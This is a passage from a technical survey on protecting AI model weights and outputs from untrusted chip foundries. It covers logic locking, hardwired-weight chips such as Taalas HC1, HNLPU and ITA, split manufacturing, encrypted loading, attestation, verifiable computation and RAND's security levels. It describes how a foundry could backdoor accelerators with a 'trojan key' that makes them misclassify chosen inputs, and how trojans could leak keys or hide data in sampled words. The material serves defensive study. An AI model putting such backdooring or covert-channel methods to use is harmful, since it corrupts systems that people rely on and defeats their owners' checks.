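Tamper-proof memory is the best of these against a foundry, but it doesn't answer the objection that Engels and colleagues raised against logic locking, that a foundry could read the key while the chip is using it. Li and colleagues argue that LLA resists probing because only delay circuits lie between the array and the locking module. But their threat model excludes attacks that read the key itself, which is what a foundry would most want to do. A foundry could also alter the circuits that guard the key.

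If the same published file has to run on every licensed chip, those chips all need the same key or a way to derive it. If that key leaked, anyone who had it could do the shuffle in software and run the model on any hardware. The owner could lock the next model with a new key, but couldn't recall copies of the old one already in circulation.

LLA also wouldn't stop a foundry from overproducing the accelerator. A surplus chip without the key can't run the locked model, but it can run any unlocked one, so it would still be worth selling.

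### A wrong key that acts as a backdoor

In *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) did make the foundry the attacker. The foundry makes extra copies of an accelerator protected by ordinary logic locks, as in the usual piracy scenario, but activates them with a particular wrong key, which the researchers call a trojan key, instead of looking for the right one. The chips work almost normally but misclassify one category of input. The foundry then sells them on the grey market, and they might end up in face-recognition systems or self-driving cars.

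The attack exploits locks such as SARLock, in which a wrong key causes very few errors. The key determines which inputs trigger those errors, so a foundry that can choose the key can influence which inputs are affected.

The foundry in this scenario has the locked netlist and a working chip with its test circuitry enabled. It can't change the model's weights. It also needs someone (the buyer, a distributor or the foundry itself) to load the model onto the surplus chips.

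Xu and colleagues simulated the attack on three image-recognition networks. In each, they locked a single neuron and looked for a key that would make the accelerator fail on a chosen category. They tried two categories per network and found a key in all six cases.

| Network | Images | Fall in accuracy for the chosen category | Average fall for other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multilayer network | Handwritten digits | 37 and 42 points | 1.5 points |
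| ResNet18 | Everyday objects and animals | 51 and 65 points | 2.0 points |
| ResNeXt29 | Everyday objects and animals | 70 and 79 points | 1.7 points |

Individual results varied around these averages. In one test on the smallest network, accuracy for another category fell by 22 points. On ResNeXt29, the attack worked equally well whether the locked circuit handled one, three or five of the model's neurons. A circuit might handle several neurons in a real accelerator that reuses its circuits.

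The attack was much less effective at producing a particular wrong answer. When the researchers tried to make ResNet18 mistake one chosen category for another, the chance of that mistake rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average. They explain that the attacker controls when the error occurs but not how large it is. The results therefore support the idea that an attacker could make a face-recognition system fail to recognise someone, but give little support to the idea that an attacker could make it mistake an intruder for a specific employee.

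A careful buyer would also notice, because with ten equally common categories, the ResNeXt29 result amounts to a loss of about 9 points in overall accuracy, and testing each category separately would reveal the cause. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their triggers aren't very stealthy and their networks are small by modern standards. In a larger network, each neuron would matter less, but one locked circuit would probably serve many neurons.

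They don't propose a defence, but they suggest studying locks that distribute errors differently. A lock would prevent this attack if every wrong key ruined the output. LLA's results with random wrong keys are encouraging, but testing random keys can't rule out exceptions. An owner could also design the chip to accept only keys that the owner has approved, as EPIC does, but this works only if the foundry builds the check as designed.

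### Secret weights on an untrustworthy chip

Unlike the trojans in the previous section, a trojan key doesn't require the foundry to change the circuit, so an inspector who compared the chip with its layout would find nothing wrong. The model's weights are also unaltered, so the fault is entirely in the key. Adding the lock therefore gave the foundry a way to corrupt the chip.

A chip can also hold the right key, keep it secret and still give wrong answers because of a hardware trojan. The trojan in *HAMLOCK*, for example, works together with small changes to the model. A model lock doesn't detect such trojans because it checks only whether the chip has the key.

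*Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (Oesch, Weber and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on devices outside data centres, treats the secrecy of a model and the correctness of its results as independent goals. It also distinguishes between an attacker who copies a locked model, one who recovers usable weights, and one who keeps querying a licensed device. A lock may stop the first without stopping the other two. The survey cites the attack on HPNN, which never read the key from the hardware, and concludes that keeping the key secret is "not sufficient".

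Which goal matters more depends on the owner's business. A company that sends its model to customers has good reason to want even an imperfect lock, because it no longer controls the weights. A company that runs its models in its own data centres gains less from a lock, since a thief would first have to steal the weights. It would still need to know that its chips compute correctly, which a model lock can't verify.

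## Model weights built into the wiring: Taalas, HNLPU and ITA

A company that runs its own models can keep the weights away from the foundry by loading them after the chips arrive. In some recent designs, however, the weights are hardwired, so the layout file sent to the foundry also contains the model.

The HC1 chip from the Toronto start-up Taalas, the Chinese research design HNLPU, and ITA, a proposal from a computer scientist in Oklahoma, all store model weights in ordinary connections, meaning which wire joins which other wire or transistor. None uses coupling between wires, as crosstalk logic does. They are therefore easier for the foundry to read than a crosstalk gate, because it can see the connections in the layout without calculating any capacitances.

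### Why designers give up loadable weights

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, an ordinary processor has to fetch the weights from memory again. Li (2025), in *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, estimates the energy this takes for a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, if fetching one bit costs 20 trillionths of a joule:

$$14 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes} \times 8 \times 20 \times 10^{-12} \text{ J} = 2.24 \text{ J per token}$$

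At that rate, a 500-token reply would use about 1,100 joules on memory alone, enough to run a 10-watt lamp for nearly two minutes. A data centre can fetch each weight once and use it for many customers' requests at the same time, so hardwiring would save less energy there.

Each weight in a hardwired chip sits where the calculation uses it, so the chip doesn't fetch weights. The arithmetic can also be simpler, since a circuit that only multiplies by 5 is smaller than one that can multiply by any number. However, the chip runs only one model, and a new model needs new masks.

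The main motive in all three cases is to run models faster and with less energy. AMD (2026) said it was buying Taalas for inference performance and efficiency, where inference means running a finished model as opposed to training it. Only Li also presents hardwiring as a security measure.

### HC1: a Llama model in two metal layers

Taalas introduced its HC1 chip in February 2026. According to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, TSMC makes it on a 6-nanometre process. It has 53 billion transistors and measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest size current equipment can print in one piece.

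HC1 runs Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights. The weights are in mask ROM, a read-only memory whose contents are fixed by the masks used to make the chip. Ordinary memory beside it holds the record of the current conversation and any fine-tuning the owner loads later. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) gives the chip's speed as nearly 17,000 tokens per second. Taalas said this was 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power.

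Switching to another model means changing only two layers of metal. CBINEWS gives the total as more than 100 layers, which must include the many that form the transistors. If nothing else differs between the chips for two models, everything specific to a model, including every weight, must be in those two layers, although the article's title suggests that the weights are in the transistors.

Taalas co-founder Ljubisa Bajic told The Next Platform that a single transistor can store four bits and do the related multiplication. At four bits each, 8 billion weights take up 4 gigabytes. Designers often give some weights more precision than others, and at three to six bits per weight the total would be 3 to 6 gigabytes. TSMC needs all of that information to make the chip.

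In this case the foundry learned nothing valuable, because Meta had already published the weights, but it would if the model were secret. The Next Platform suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI might order chips for their own models. Taalas offers to turn a customer's weights into working cards in two months, using a process it developed with TSMC. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, says that training a model costs 100 times as much as having custom chips made for it. By that estimate, a customer with a secret model would be giving the foundry something worth far more than the manufacturing contract.

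Taalas keeps secret how the single transistor works. Bajic calls it a clever trick that the company doesn't want to broadcast. This security by obscurity is aimed at competitors, and it might well slow down one that has to work from a finished chip. It can't do much against TSMC, which makes the transistor. The Next Platform also found 14 patent filings under Bajic's name, and a patent has to explain the invention it covers.

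AMD announced on August 6, 2026, that it would buy Taalas, and said on November 17 that it had completed the purchase (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price was about $2.9 billion in cash and shares, including up to $1.4 billion that depends on certain conditions. AMD plans to build Taalas's hardwiring technology into its future accelerators and combine it with its graphics processors. SiliconANGLE compares the deal with Nvidia's agreement to license inference technology from Groq, another chip company, for a reported $20 billion.

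### HNLPU: a wire's destination as a weight

The HNLPU design comes from *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), by Liu, Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. They wanted to hardwire OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, which has about 120 billion four-bit weights and is much larger than the model in HC1.

The obvious method is to give every weight its own small multiplier, built for that value. Liu and colleagues estimate that this would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon on a 5-nanometre process. The designer would have to divide it among more than 200 chips, all with different masks, and the masks alone would cost $6 billion.

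Their method takes advantage of the fact that a 4-bit weight can have only 16 values. A neuron in this model multiplies 2,880 inputs by 2,880 weights and adds up the results, so many of the inputs must share a weight. The chip can add those inputs together first and multiply once:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2880} w_i x_i \;=\; \sum_{v} \; v \times (\text{sum of the inputs whose weight is } v)$$

Suppose a neuron has the inputs 1, 4, 5 and 2, with weights of 2, 3, 2 and 3. Multiplying each input by its weight and adding the results gives 2 + 12 + 10 + 6 = 30. Adding the inputs that share a weight first gives 2 × (1 + 5) + 3 × (4 + 2), which is also 30 but takes two multiplications instead of four. The real design uses 16 multiplications in place of 2,880.

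Each neuron's circuit therefore has 16 regions, one for each possible weight. To give an input a weight of 3, the designer runs a wire from that input to the region for 3. The chip stores the weight only in the wire's destination. Choosing one of 16 destinations takes four bits of information ($\log_2 16 = 4$).

The inputs arrive one bit at a time, so a region mostly has to count how many of its wires carry a 1. Liu and colleagues wanted the same transistors to work for any set of weights, so they couldn't know in advance how many inputs each region would get. They gave every neuron 106 small counters with 32 inputs each, and the upper wiring determines which counters serve which value. The worst-case distribution of 2,880 inputs among 16 values needs 105 counters, so 106 are always enough.

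### Why the weights are in metal layers 8 to 11

Mask prices determine the choice of layers. A 5-nanometre process uses extreme ultraviolet light to print its finest features, which are in the transistors and lowest wiring. Masks for that light cost roughly five to eight times as much as ordinary ones. Wires from the eighth metal layer upwards are coarse enough to print with the older, cheaper method.

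HNLPU spreads the model over 16 chips. Because the weights are only in layers 8 to 11, all 16 chips can share 60 of their 70 masks, including all the expensive ones.

| Masks for all 16 chips | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A full set for each chip | $480 million |
| 60 shared masks, the rest different for each chip | $65 million |
| New weights for the same design | $37 million |

New weights therefore cost about $2.3 million in masks per chip. The foundry could stock wafers finished up to layer 7 and add the weights when an order came in. Liu and colleagues compare this to the sea-of-gates chips of the 1990s, which manufacturers made as wafers full of unconnected gates and wired up later.

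The evidence for HNLPU comes from design software and simulation, whereas HC1 is a real chip. Liu and colleagues produced a detailed layout, which passed the standard pre-manufacture checks and met its timing target of one gigahertz. They modelled the links between the chips separately.

The HNLPU paper reports 249,960 tokens per second for the whole system and 45 for one Nvidia H100, a ratio of about 5,555. That comparison looks generous to HNLPU, which can work on 216 pieces of text at once, while 45 tokens per second is more like the speed a single user would see on an H100. If the HNLPU figure assumes a full load, each text gets about 1,160 tokens per second, which would still be 26 times the H100's figure.

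The paper doesn't discuss security. At four bits each, the model's 120 billion weights take up 60 gigabytes, or 3.75 gigabytes per chip, about the same as in HC1. A foundry that made all 16 chips would have nearly the whole model. It would lack the embedding tables, a small part of the model that HNLPU keeps in separate memory chips. These tables convert each token into the 2,880 numbers that enter the first layer, so the model can't process text without them. A thief with enough computing power could probably train replacements, which is also a weakness of the LLA lock. Nobody would need to do that for GPT-oss, because OpenAI has published its weights.

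### ITA and the price of extracting a model

Li, of Oklahoma Christian University, proposes a cheaper chip for laptops and other small devices, the Immutable Tensor Architecture (ITA), made on a 28- or 40-nanometre process. Each chip holds one model, and Li compares it to the game cartridges of the 1980s.

ITA turns each weight into a tiny circuit. To multiply a number by 0.375, for example, the chip adds a quarter of it to an eighth of it. Dividing by four or eight in binary only shifts the digits, which takes wires but no gates, so one adder replaces a multiplier. If a weight is close enough to zero, the designer leaves its circuit out. The host computer converts tokens into numbers and handles attention, the step in which the model relates each word to the earlier ones.

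Li has not made a chip. The results come from calculations and from tests on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Li's estimates of gate count and chip area are inconsistent. Li estimates 243 gates for each multiply-and-add circuit, but the 520 square millimetres estimated for a model with 1.1 billion weights leaves less than half a square micrometre per weight, about enough room for one gate. The area estimate seems to assume compact read-only memory cells rather than the logic assumed in the gate count. In the FPGA test, a network with just 16,384 hardwired weights needed more than three times the logic available on the device.

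The abstract says that ITA raises the cost of extracting a model "from $2,000 (software dump) to over $50,000". Here are the paper's figures, with two rental totals worked out from its daily rate:

| Way to get the weights | Cost |
|---|---|
| Copy the file from an ordinary computer | $0 for equipment in the text, $1,000 in a chart, $2,000 in the abstract |
| Buy a laboratory for reverse engineering | $500,000 to $2 million |
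| Rent one at $5,000 to $10,000 a day, every day for three to six months | $450,000 to $1.8 million |
| Rent one for five to ten days | About $50,000 |
| Measure power use or electromagnetic signals | $70,000 for an oscilloscope and probes |

Li's own estimate is that the work would take three to six months, so the $50,000 figure makes sense only if the attacker needs the laboratory for a week or two and spends the rest of the time at a desk. Even then, it leaves out months of pay for people with doctoral-level expertise. "Over $50,000" is correct as a minimum, but anyone starting from a finished chip should expect to pay several times that.

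The work could also take longer. At the speed of Puschner and colleagues' 28-nanometre inspection, a single microscope would take more than two years to photograph one layer of ITA's 520-square-millimetre chip.

An attacker's pictures of the chip don't have to be perfect, because a language model can usually tolerate a few thousand wrong weights out of a billion, unless they happen to be among the critical ones. In a processor, a few wrong connections can ruin the logic. Li acknowledges that a fixed weight produces the same power signature every time, so a patient attacker could collect measurements over millions of cycles. Nobody has shown that this works for billions of weights, and it would take much more work than finding a 128-bit key.

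All of this assumes that the attacker is a buyer. Li lists three reasons for stealing a model (piracy, competitive intelligence and preparing attacks on it) but doesn't consider the foundry as a possible thief. A foundry can extract the netlist from the layout file, so it doesn't need the laboratory that accounts for most of the cost. It would still have to turn the netlist back into a list of weights, but that is a software task, and the same few kinds of circuit recur throughout the chip. The paper's cost barrier, whether it is $50,000 or $1 million, therefore mostly doesn't apply to the foundry.

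For models that cost more than $50 million to train, Li recommends adding physical unclonable functions and secure boot. Neither would hide the weights from the foundry. Secure boot checks software when a device starts, and the ITA chip doesn't run any. A physical unclonable function gives each chip its own number, but the weights are the same in every copy and are already in the layout.

### Surplus chips and altered weights

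A foundry could copy the model without reading the weights, simply by making extra chips. A surplus HC1 would contain Llama 3.1 8B and be ready to use, whereas a surplus ordinary accelerator would contain no model. To run the model on HNLPU, the foundry would need all 16 chips and the embedding tables.

A leak would also be permanent. The owner of a locked model can change the key for the next release, but the owner of a hardwired model has to send the foundry the new weights too. Liu and colleagues assume in one of their cost estimates that this happens every year.

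Hardwiring makes it easier to alter the model too. A foundry that makes hardwired chips can change the weights because they are part of what it manufactures, whereas the foundry in the trojan-key attack of Xu and colleagues had no way to change them. In HNLPU, routing a wire to a different region changes the weight. The foundry also has nearly the whole model, so it could use software to predict what a change would do. Reading the layout of an ordinary accelerator helps much less with altering the model, because that layout contains no information about the model.

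Inspectors who look for extra or replaced gates would miss such a change, because it leaves the transistors as they were. To find it, they would have to compare the upper wiring with the layout. In HNLPU those wires are fairly wide and closer to the surface than the fine ones, which makes the comparison easier. But the neurons cover about 573 square millimetres on each of 16 chips, or more than 9,000 square millimetres in total. Checking a sample of that area would probably reveal widespread changes but miss the tampering if only a handful of wires were changed.

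The owner could also compare the chip's answers with those of the same model running in software. That should catch any change that affects ordinary use, but not one designed to affect only rare inputs.

The table shows what a company would hold if it made the layers containing the weights and had a description of the layers below.

| Design | Where the weights are | What the company would hold | Evidence for the design |
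|---|---|---|---|
| HC1 | Two metal layers | About 3 to 6 GB of weights, without any fine-tuning loaded later | Working chip |
| HNLPU | Metal layers 8 to 11 | About 60 GB across 16 chips, without the embedding tables | Layout and simulation |
| ITA, 1.1 billion weights | Wiring and logic | About 0.55 GB, without the part that runs on the host | Calculations and FPGA tests |

The mask maker would have the same information if it is a separate company.

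### A second maker for the layers with the weights

If the weights are only in the upper wiring, an owner could in principle have an untrusted foundry make everything below it and a trusted company add that wiring. This is split manufacturing, applied to a model instead of a circuit. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Li discusses it, although Liu and colleagues' design suits it unusually well.

HNLPU's lower layers shouldn't contain the clues that help a foundry guess the missing wiring of an ordinary split chip, because their layout is complete before anyone chooses the weights and is the same for every set of weights. In Sengupta and colleagues' terms, knowing the positions of the gates wouldn't reduce the foundry's uncertainty about the connections at all. The foundry would learn only the model's size and structure, such as the 2,880 inputs per neuron.

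Polla expected design quality to suffer under a similar approach, in which the trusted plant wires up a regular array of transistors. HNLPU might largely avoid this problem because a neural network is already regular, and its reported performance includes the overhead of using identical neurons.

The trusted company wouldn't need the most advanced equipment. According to Liu and colleagues, the older printing method can make wires about 40 to 45 nanometres wide in a single exposure. The company would still have to accept half-finished 5-nanometre wafers from a competitor and line up its vias with connection points on layer 7, which designers might have to enlarge. If any of the power wiring is above layer 11, the trusted company would have to add that too, because otherwise the wafers would go back to the first foundry with the weights on them.

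The first foundry must also never get hold of a finished chip, since the weights would be in the part that is easiest to photograph. Keeping finished chips from that foundry may be more realistic for HNLPU than for most products. Liu and colleagues think one system of 16 chips could meet the demand for a high-volume service, and an owner with a few such systems in its own data centre could keep track of every chip.

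The case for splitting HC1 is harder to judge because Taalas hasn't disclosed the details of the architecture, and The Next Platform's account doesn't identify the two layers that change. An older plant might be able to make them if they are near the top, but if they are near the transistors, the trusted company would need equipment nearly as good as TSMC's and would also have to add all the wiring above them.

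Splitting wouldn't suit ITA as Li describes it, because different weights need different arrangements of adders, so the transistor layout depends on the weights. A version based on read-only memory cells might keep the weights in the wiring. But ITA uses an old 28-nanometre process, for which Li estimates that a set of masks costs $2 million to $3 million, compared with about $30 million at 5 nanometres. More companies can manufacture at 28 nanometres than at 5, so the owner might find one it trusts to make the whole chip.

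Even a perfect split would leave the first foundry in control of much of HNLPU. About 30 percent of each chip consists of circuits other than the hardwired neurons. These circuits calculate attention, choose the next token, store the conversation and pass data between chips. They do the same job whatever the weights are, so a foundry could put a trojan in them without knowing the weights.

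## Weights loaded after manufacture and results that can be checked

An ordinary AI accelerator leaves the foundry without a model, so the layout file doesn't contain the weights. The owner installs the chip in a server and copies the weights into the chip's memory whenever the model starts.

The foundry can still alter the circuits that will later handle the weights. The manufactured trojans that leaked a key or gave a program control of the processor didn't depend on what the owner planned to run.

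Leaking the weights would be slow. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that the most advanced models are terabytes in size. A trojan that leaked 1,000 bits per second through small variations in power use would need about 250 years to send one terabyte, but a quarter of a second to send a 256-bit key. An attacker would therefore probably target a key, or the permission that lets a program copy the weights over an ordinary network connection.

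### Encrypted loading

The owner can keep the weights secret on their way to the chip by encrypting them so that only the accelerator can decrypt them. Nvidia offers this as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware features that protect data while a chip is using it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains how it works on two generations of Nvidia accelerators.

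The owner's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server that the main processor shields even from the server's administrators. The driver, which is the program that controls the accelerator, and the accelerator's built-in software, or firmware, establish a secret key through a Diffie-Hellman exchange. This exchange lets two parties derive the same secret from messages that an eavesdropper can read. The driver then encrypts the weights and places them in an unprotected area of memory. The accelerator fetches them, decrypts them internally and keeps them in its own protected memory.

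The encryption also attaches a tag to each message, calculated from the contents and the key. If someone alters the message, the tag no longer matches and the accelerator rejects it. A running count stops anyone from replaying a recorded message. Blackwell accelerators can also encrypt the data they send each other, but Hopper's eight-chip mode leaves that traffic unencrypted. Nvidia reports that models run at up to 98 percent of their normal speed with the protection on, which is presumably the best case.

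All this assumes that the accelerator works as its designers intended. The arithmetic circuits need decrypted weights, so a trojan beside them could read those weights. Nvidia's documentation describes an arrangement for AI companies with dedicated servers, in which the company has to trust its own software and administrators but not the owner of the infrastructure. The company still has to trust the chip, including anything the foundry added.

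### Attestation and the key inside the chip

Encryption is of little use if the owner sends the weights to an impostor. In attestation, the accelerator sends a signed statement of its identity, firmware and settings, which the owner checks before sending anything. According to Nvidia, the accelerator signs with a private key that is fused (permanently written) into the chip during manufacturing and can't be read by software. When the chip starts, a small built-in mechanism called the root of trust checks the key, and the chip loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

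The owner also needs a way to judge the statement. Intel runs a service that checks the main processor's statement and forwards the accelerator's to Nvidia. Intel warns that checking the accelerator alone isn't a complete solution. Nvidia thus designs the accelerator, signs its firmware and judges the evidence. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) points out that the system is proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, so outsiders have trouble forming their own view.

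Attestation can't reveal a trojan in the circuitry. An altered chip would have a genuine key and firmware, so it would sign the same statement as an unaltered one.

The owner also has to trust whoever installed the key. If a foundry or test company fused the key into the chip and kept a copy, it could make an ordinary computer pass for a protected accelerator. Anyone who sent a model to that computer would be giving the weights away. A chip could instead generate its own key, as in the locking scheme EPIC, so that no installer saw it. RAND recommends this for the key that encrypts the weights. The owner would then depend on the chip's random numbers, which a foundry could make predictable, as Becker and colleagues showed in simulation.

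### A check that takes less work than the calculation

The owner could check the advanced chip's answers instead of trusting the chip. The check has to take less computation than the original calculation. Repeating every calculation on a trusted chip would work, but then the owner would gain little from the advanced one.

For the multiplications that make up most of a neural network's work, it can be. A layer multiplies a table of weights $W$ by a list of inputs $x$ to get a list of outputs $y$. In a method based on one that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed in the 1970s, the checker picks a list of secret random numbers $r$ and calculates $s = rW$ once, in advance. For each answer, it then tests whether

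$$r \cdot y = s \cdot x$$

Suppose the weights are 2 and 1 in the first row and 3 and 4 in the second, and $r$ is (5, 2). Then $s$ is (16, 13). For the inputs (1, 2), the right answer is (4, 11), and both sides come to 42. If the chip returns (4, 12), the left side is 44 and the checker rejects the answer. With 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, each check takes 2,000 multiplications, while recomputing the answer takes a million.

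A chip with access to $r$ could return (6, 6), which is wrong but passes the check. The checker therefore has to keep its random numbers secret, and in practice it would pick them from a very large range.

### Verifiable ASICs

In *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), Wahby, Howald and colleagues aimed to check whole calculations made of many layers. (An ASIC is a chip designed for one purpose.) An advanced chip from an untrusted foundry computes the answer and supplies a proof, and a simpler chip from a trusted maker checks the proof.

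Their system, Zebra, treats a calculation as layers of additions and multiplications. The checker starts with the claimed outputs and asks the advanced chip unpredictable questions about them. Each reply turns into a question about the layer before, until the checker reaches the inputs, which it knows. A chip that gave a false output would have to support it with further false replies, as a lying witness does under cross-examination. The probability that a wrong result passes is less than

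$$\varepsilon = \frac{\lceil \log_2 |y| \rceil + 5d\log_2 G}{|F|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of outputs, $d$ is the number of layers and $G$ is the number of operations in each. $|F|$ is the number of different values the arithmetic allows. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations, as many outputs, and an $|F|$ of about $2^{61}$, the probability is below one in a quadrillion.

This limit holds whatever the foundry has built into the advanced chip, as long as the chip can't tamper with the checker. None of the trojan defences in earlier sections provides a comparable limit. Wahby and colleagues judge existing methods of testing, monitoring and obfuscation "not sensitive enough to defend against a truly adversarial foundry".

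The drawback is the work needed to produce the proof, which in earlier systems was at least 100,000 times that of the calculation itself. Wahby and colleagues hoped that the advantages of modern manufacturing would offset this. As a rule of thumb, a circuit's area shrinks with the square of its feature size and its energy use with the cube. Going from 350 to 7 nanometres, a factor of 50, would therefore cut area by a factor of 2,500 and energy use by a factor of 125,000.

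With a 350-nanometre checker and a 7-nanometre prover, the two chips together beat a trusted 350-nanometre chip working alone, but only on large calculations:

| Calculation | Size at which Zebra became competitive | Gain on larger jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform | About 1,000 points | 2 to 3 times |
| Elliptic-curve multiplication, used in cryptography | Several hundred at once | About 2 times |

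In general, Zebra needed a gap of more than a decade between the two manufacturing processes and a calculation with tens of thousands of operations. Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than the advanced chip would without any checks. In the largest transform, the trusted checker's calculations used over 100 times as much energy as the advanced chip's. The checker also needs data prepared in advance by a trusted machine, which the operator must regularly receive on a hard drive. These results come from design software, simulation and a cost model, not from manufactured chips.

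An owner who trusts a fairly modern foundry gains less from using a faster, untrusted chip and checking its results. Wahby and colleagues say that anyone with a trusted, up-to-date processor should probably run the calculation on it directly.

A simpler check is for the owner to order the same chip from two foundries and compare the outputs, which works unless the foundries collude. Another is to repeat a random sample of the calculations on a trusted processor. A 1 percent sample should quickly reveal a chip that often makes mistakes, but a trojan that corrupts a single important answer would have a 99 percent chance of escaping detection.

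### Proofs of neural-network inference

Neural networks are partly suited to such proofs because most of their computation is addition and multiplication. The steps between the multiplications are harder to handle. Even ReLU, one of the simplest activation functions, compares a number with zero, and Wahby and colleagues explain that comparisons can make a calculation much larger when it is put into provable form. AI chips also round numbers, but proof systems need exact arithmetic.

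Cryptographers have since found ways around these obstacles, and by 2025 they had produced proofs of inference for language models with billions of weights. But a proof typically took minutes, while the model took a fraction of a second to produce a word. That is too slow to prove every chatbot reply, though an owner could ask for proofs of a sample or of a few important decisions.

Most of this research is meant for customers who doubt that a cloud company ran the model they paid for. The same proof would expose an accelerator that miscalculated because of a trojan, if the computer checking the proof is trustworthy and has a reliable cryptographic fingerprint of the correct weights.

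### Correct answers from a chip that leaks

A proof shows that an answer is correct, but like ordinary testing, it can't reveal a trojan that leaks a key through the chip's power use.

Many proofs of inference are called "zero-knowledge", which can be misleading here because the chip producing the proof still has access to all the weights. The term means only that the proof reveals nothing about the weights to the person checking it.

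Zebra requires some isolation, which would also help with secrecy. The untrusted chip may communicate only with its checker, and Wahby and colleagues suggest that enforcing this might require separate power supplies and electromagnetic shielding. They are mainly concerned that leaked messages could help other altered chips cheat, and they acknowledge that eliminating hidden channels is a separate problem.

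If the checker accepts only the one correct answer, a trojan can hide hardly any data in that answer. However, language models usually choose words partly at random. If the untrusted chip generated the random numbers for this, a trojan could encode information in the word choices, so a trusted component would have to supply those numbers.

### Hardware advice for protecting model weights

RAND drew on interviews with security experts to define five security levels (SLs) for companies that want to protect their weights from theft. Its advice on hardware suppliers begins at SL3.

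| Level | Attackers it should stop | Advice on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Buy from reputable suppliers after a security review |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Use confidential computing, and audit the source code of all hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Use only hardware developed internally or by an extremely reliable source, and formally verify key components |

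The advice for the top two levels mostly concerns the design, so it does little about a foundry that changes the chip after the audit. Developing a chip internally doesn't help either if the company then sends the layout to another company's plant. RAND's framework covers only theft, so it doesn't deal with chips that produce wrong results. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable for the time being and singled out accelerators and network cards as a large gap in hardware auditing.

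In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, published a first draft of requirements for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. It is meant to protect the correctness of AI systems as well as the secrecy of the weights, and it warns that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing can install backdoors that "bypass all other security mechanisms".

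The draft recommends that AI companies ask chip designers for security features early, because nobody can add them once the design has gone to the foundry. It also recommends testing a sample of the delivered accelerators to confirm, for example, that the server can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, and inspecting critical hardware with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Sample tests would reveal a missing or broken feature, but not a trojan that stays inactive until it is triggered. The draft also treats keys fused during manufacturing as an "unforgeable identity", but they are unforgeable only if nobody kept a copy.

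The draft mentions obfuscation in a passage from existing NIST guidance on tampering. The guidance claims only that obfuscation makes reverse engineering and modification harder, slower and more expensive, not that it prevents them.

Thiergart and colleagues recommend using several suppliers where feasible. They note that the Trusted Foundry Program could help with some components, but that private companies can't use it unless they are working for the government. Building a trusted plant is unrealistic for most organisations. A Defense Science Board task force concluded that even the Pentagon could not feasibly pay for its own foundry.

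Other recent proposals are more general. In September 2026, NIST (2026) recommended verifiable components and purchasing rules that favour them. The think tank IFP published a proposal from the RAND team for a national programme to reach SL5, which would cover malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft.

The measures most likely to contain a leaking trojan don't depend on the chip. RAND suggests limiting the capacity of the cables that leave the secure area, so that the data sent out in a year could total no more than about 5 percent of the weights' size. A slow cable is much easier to trust than an accelerator. Thiergart and colleagues want a similar cap, no connection to outside networks, and shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power.

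RAND's experts disagreed about the caps, which some considered ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A 256-bit key would also be small enough to get past any such limit, but an attacker would need the encrypted weights as well to make use of it.
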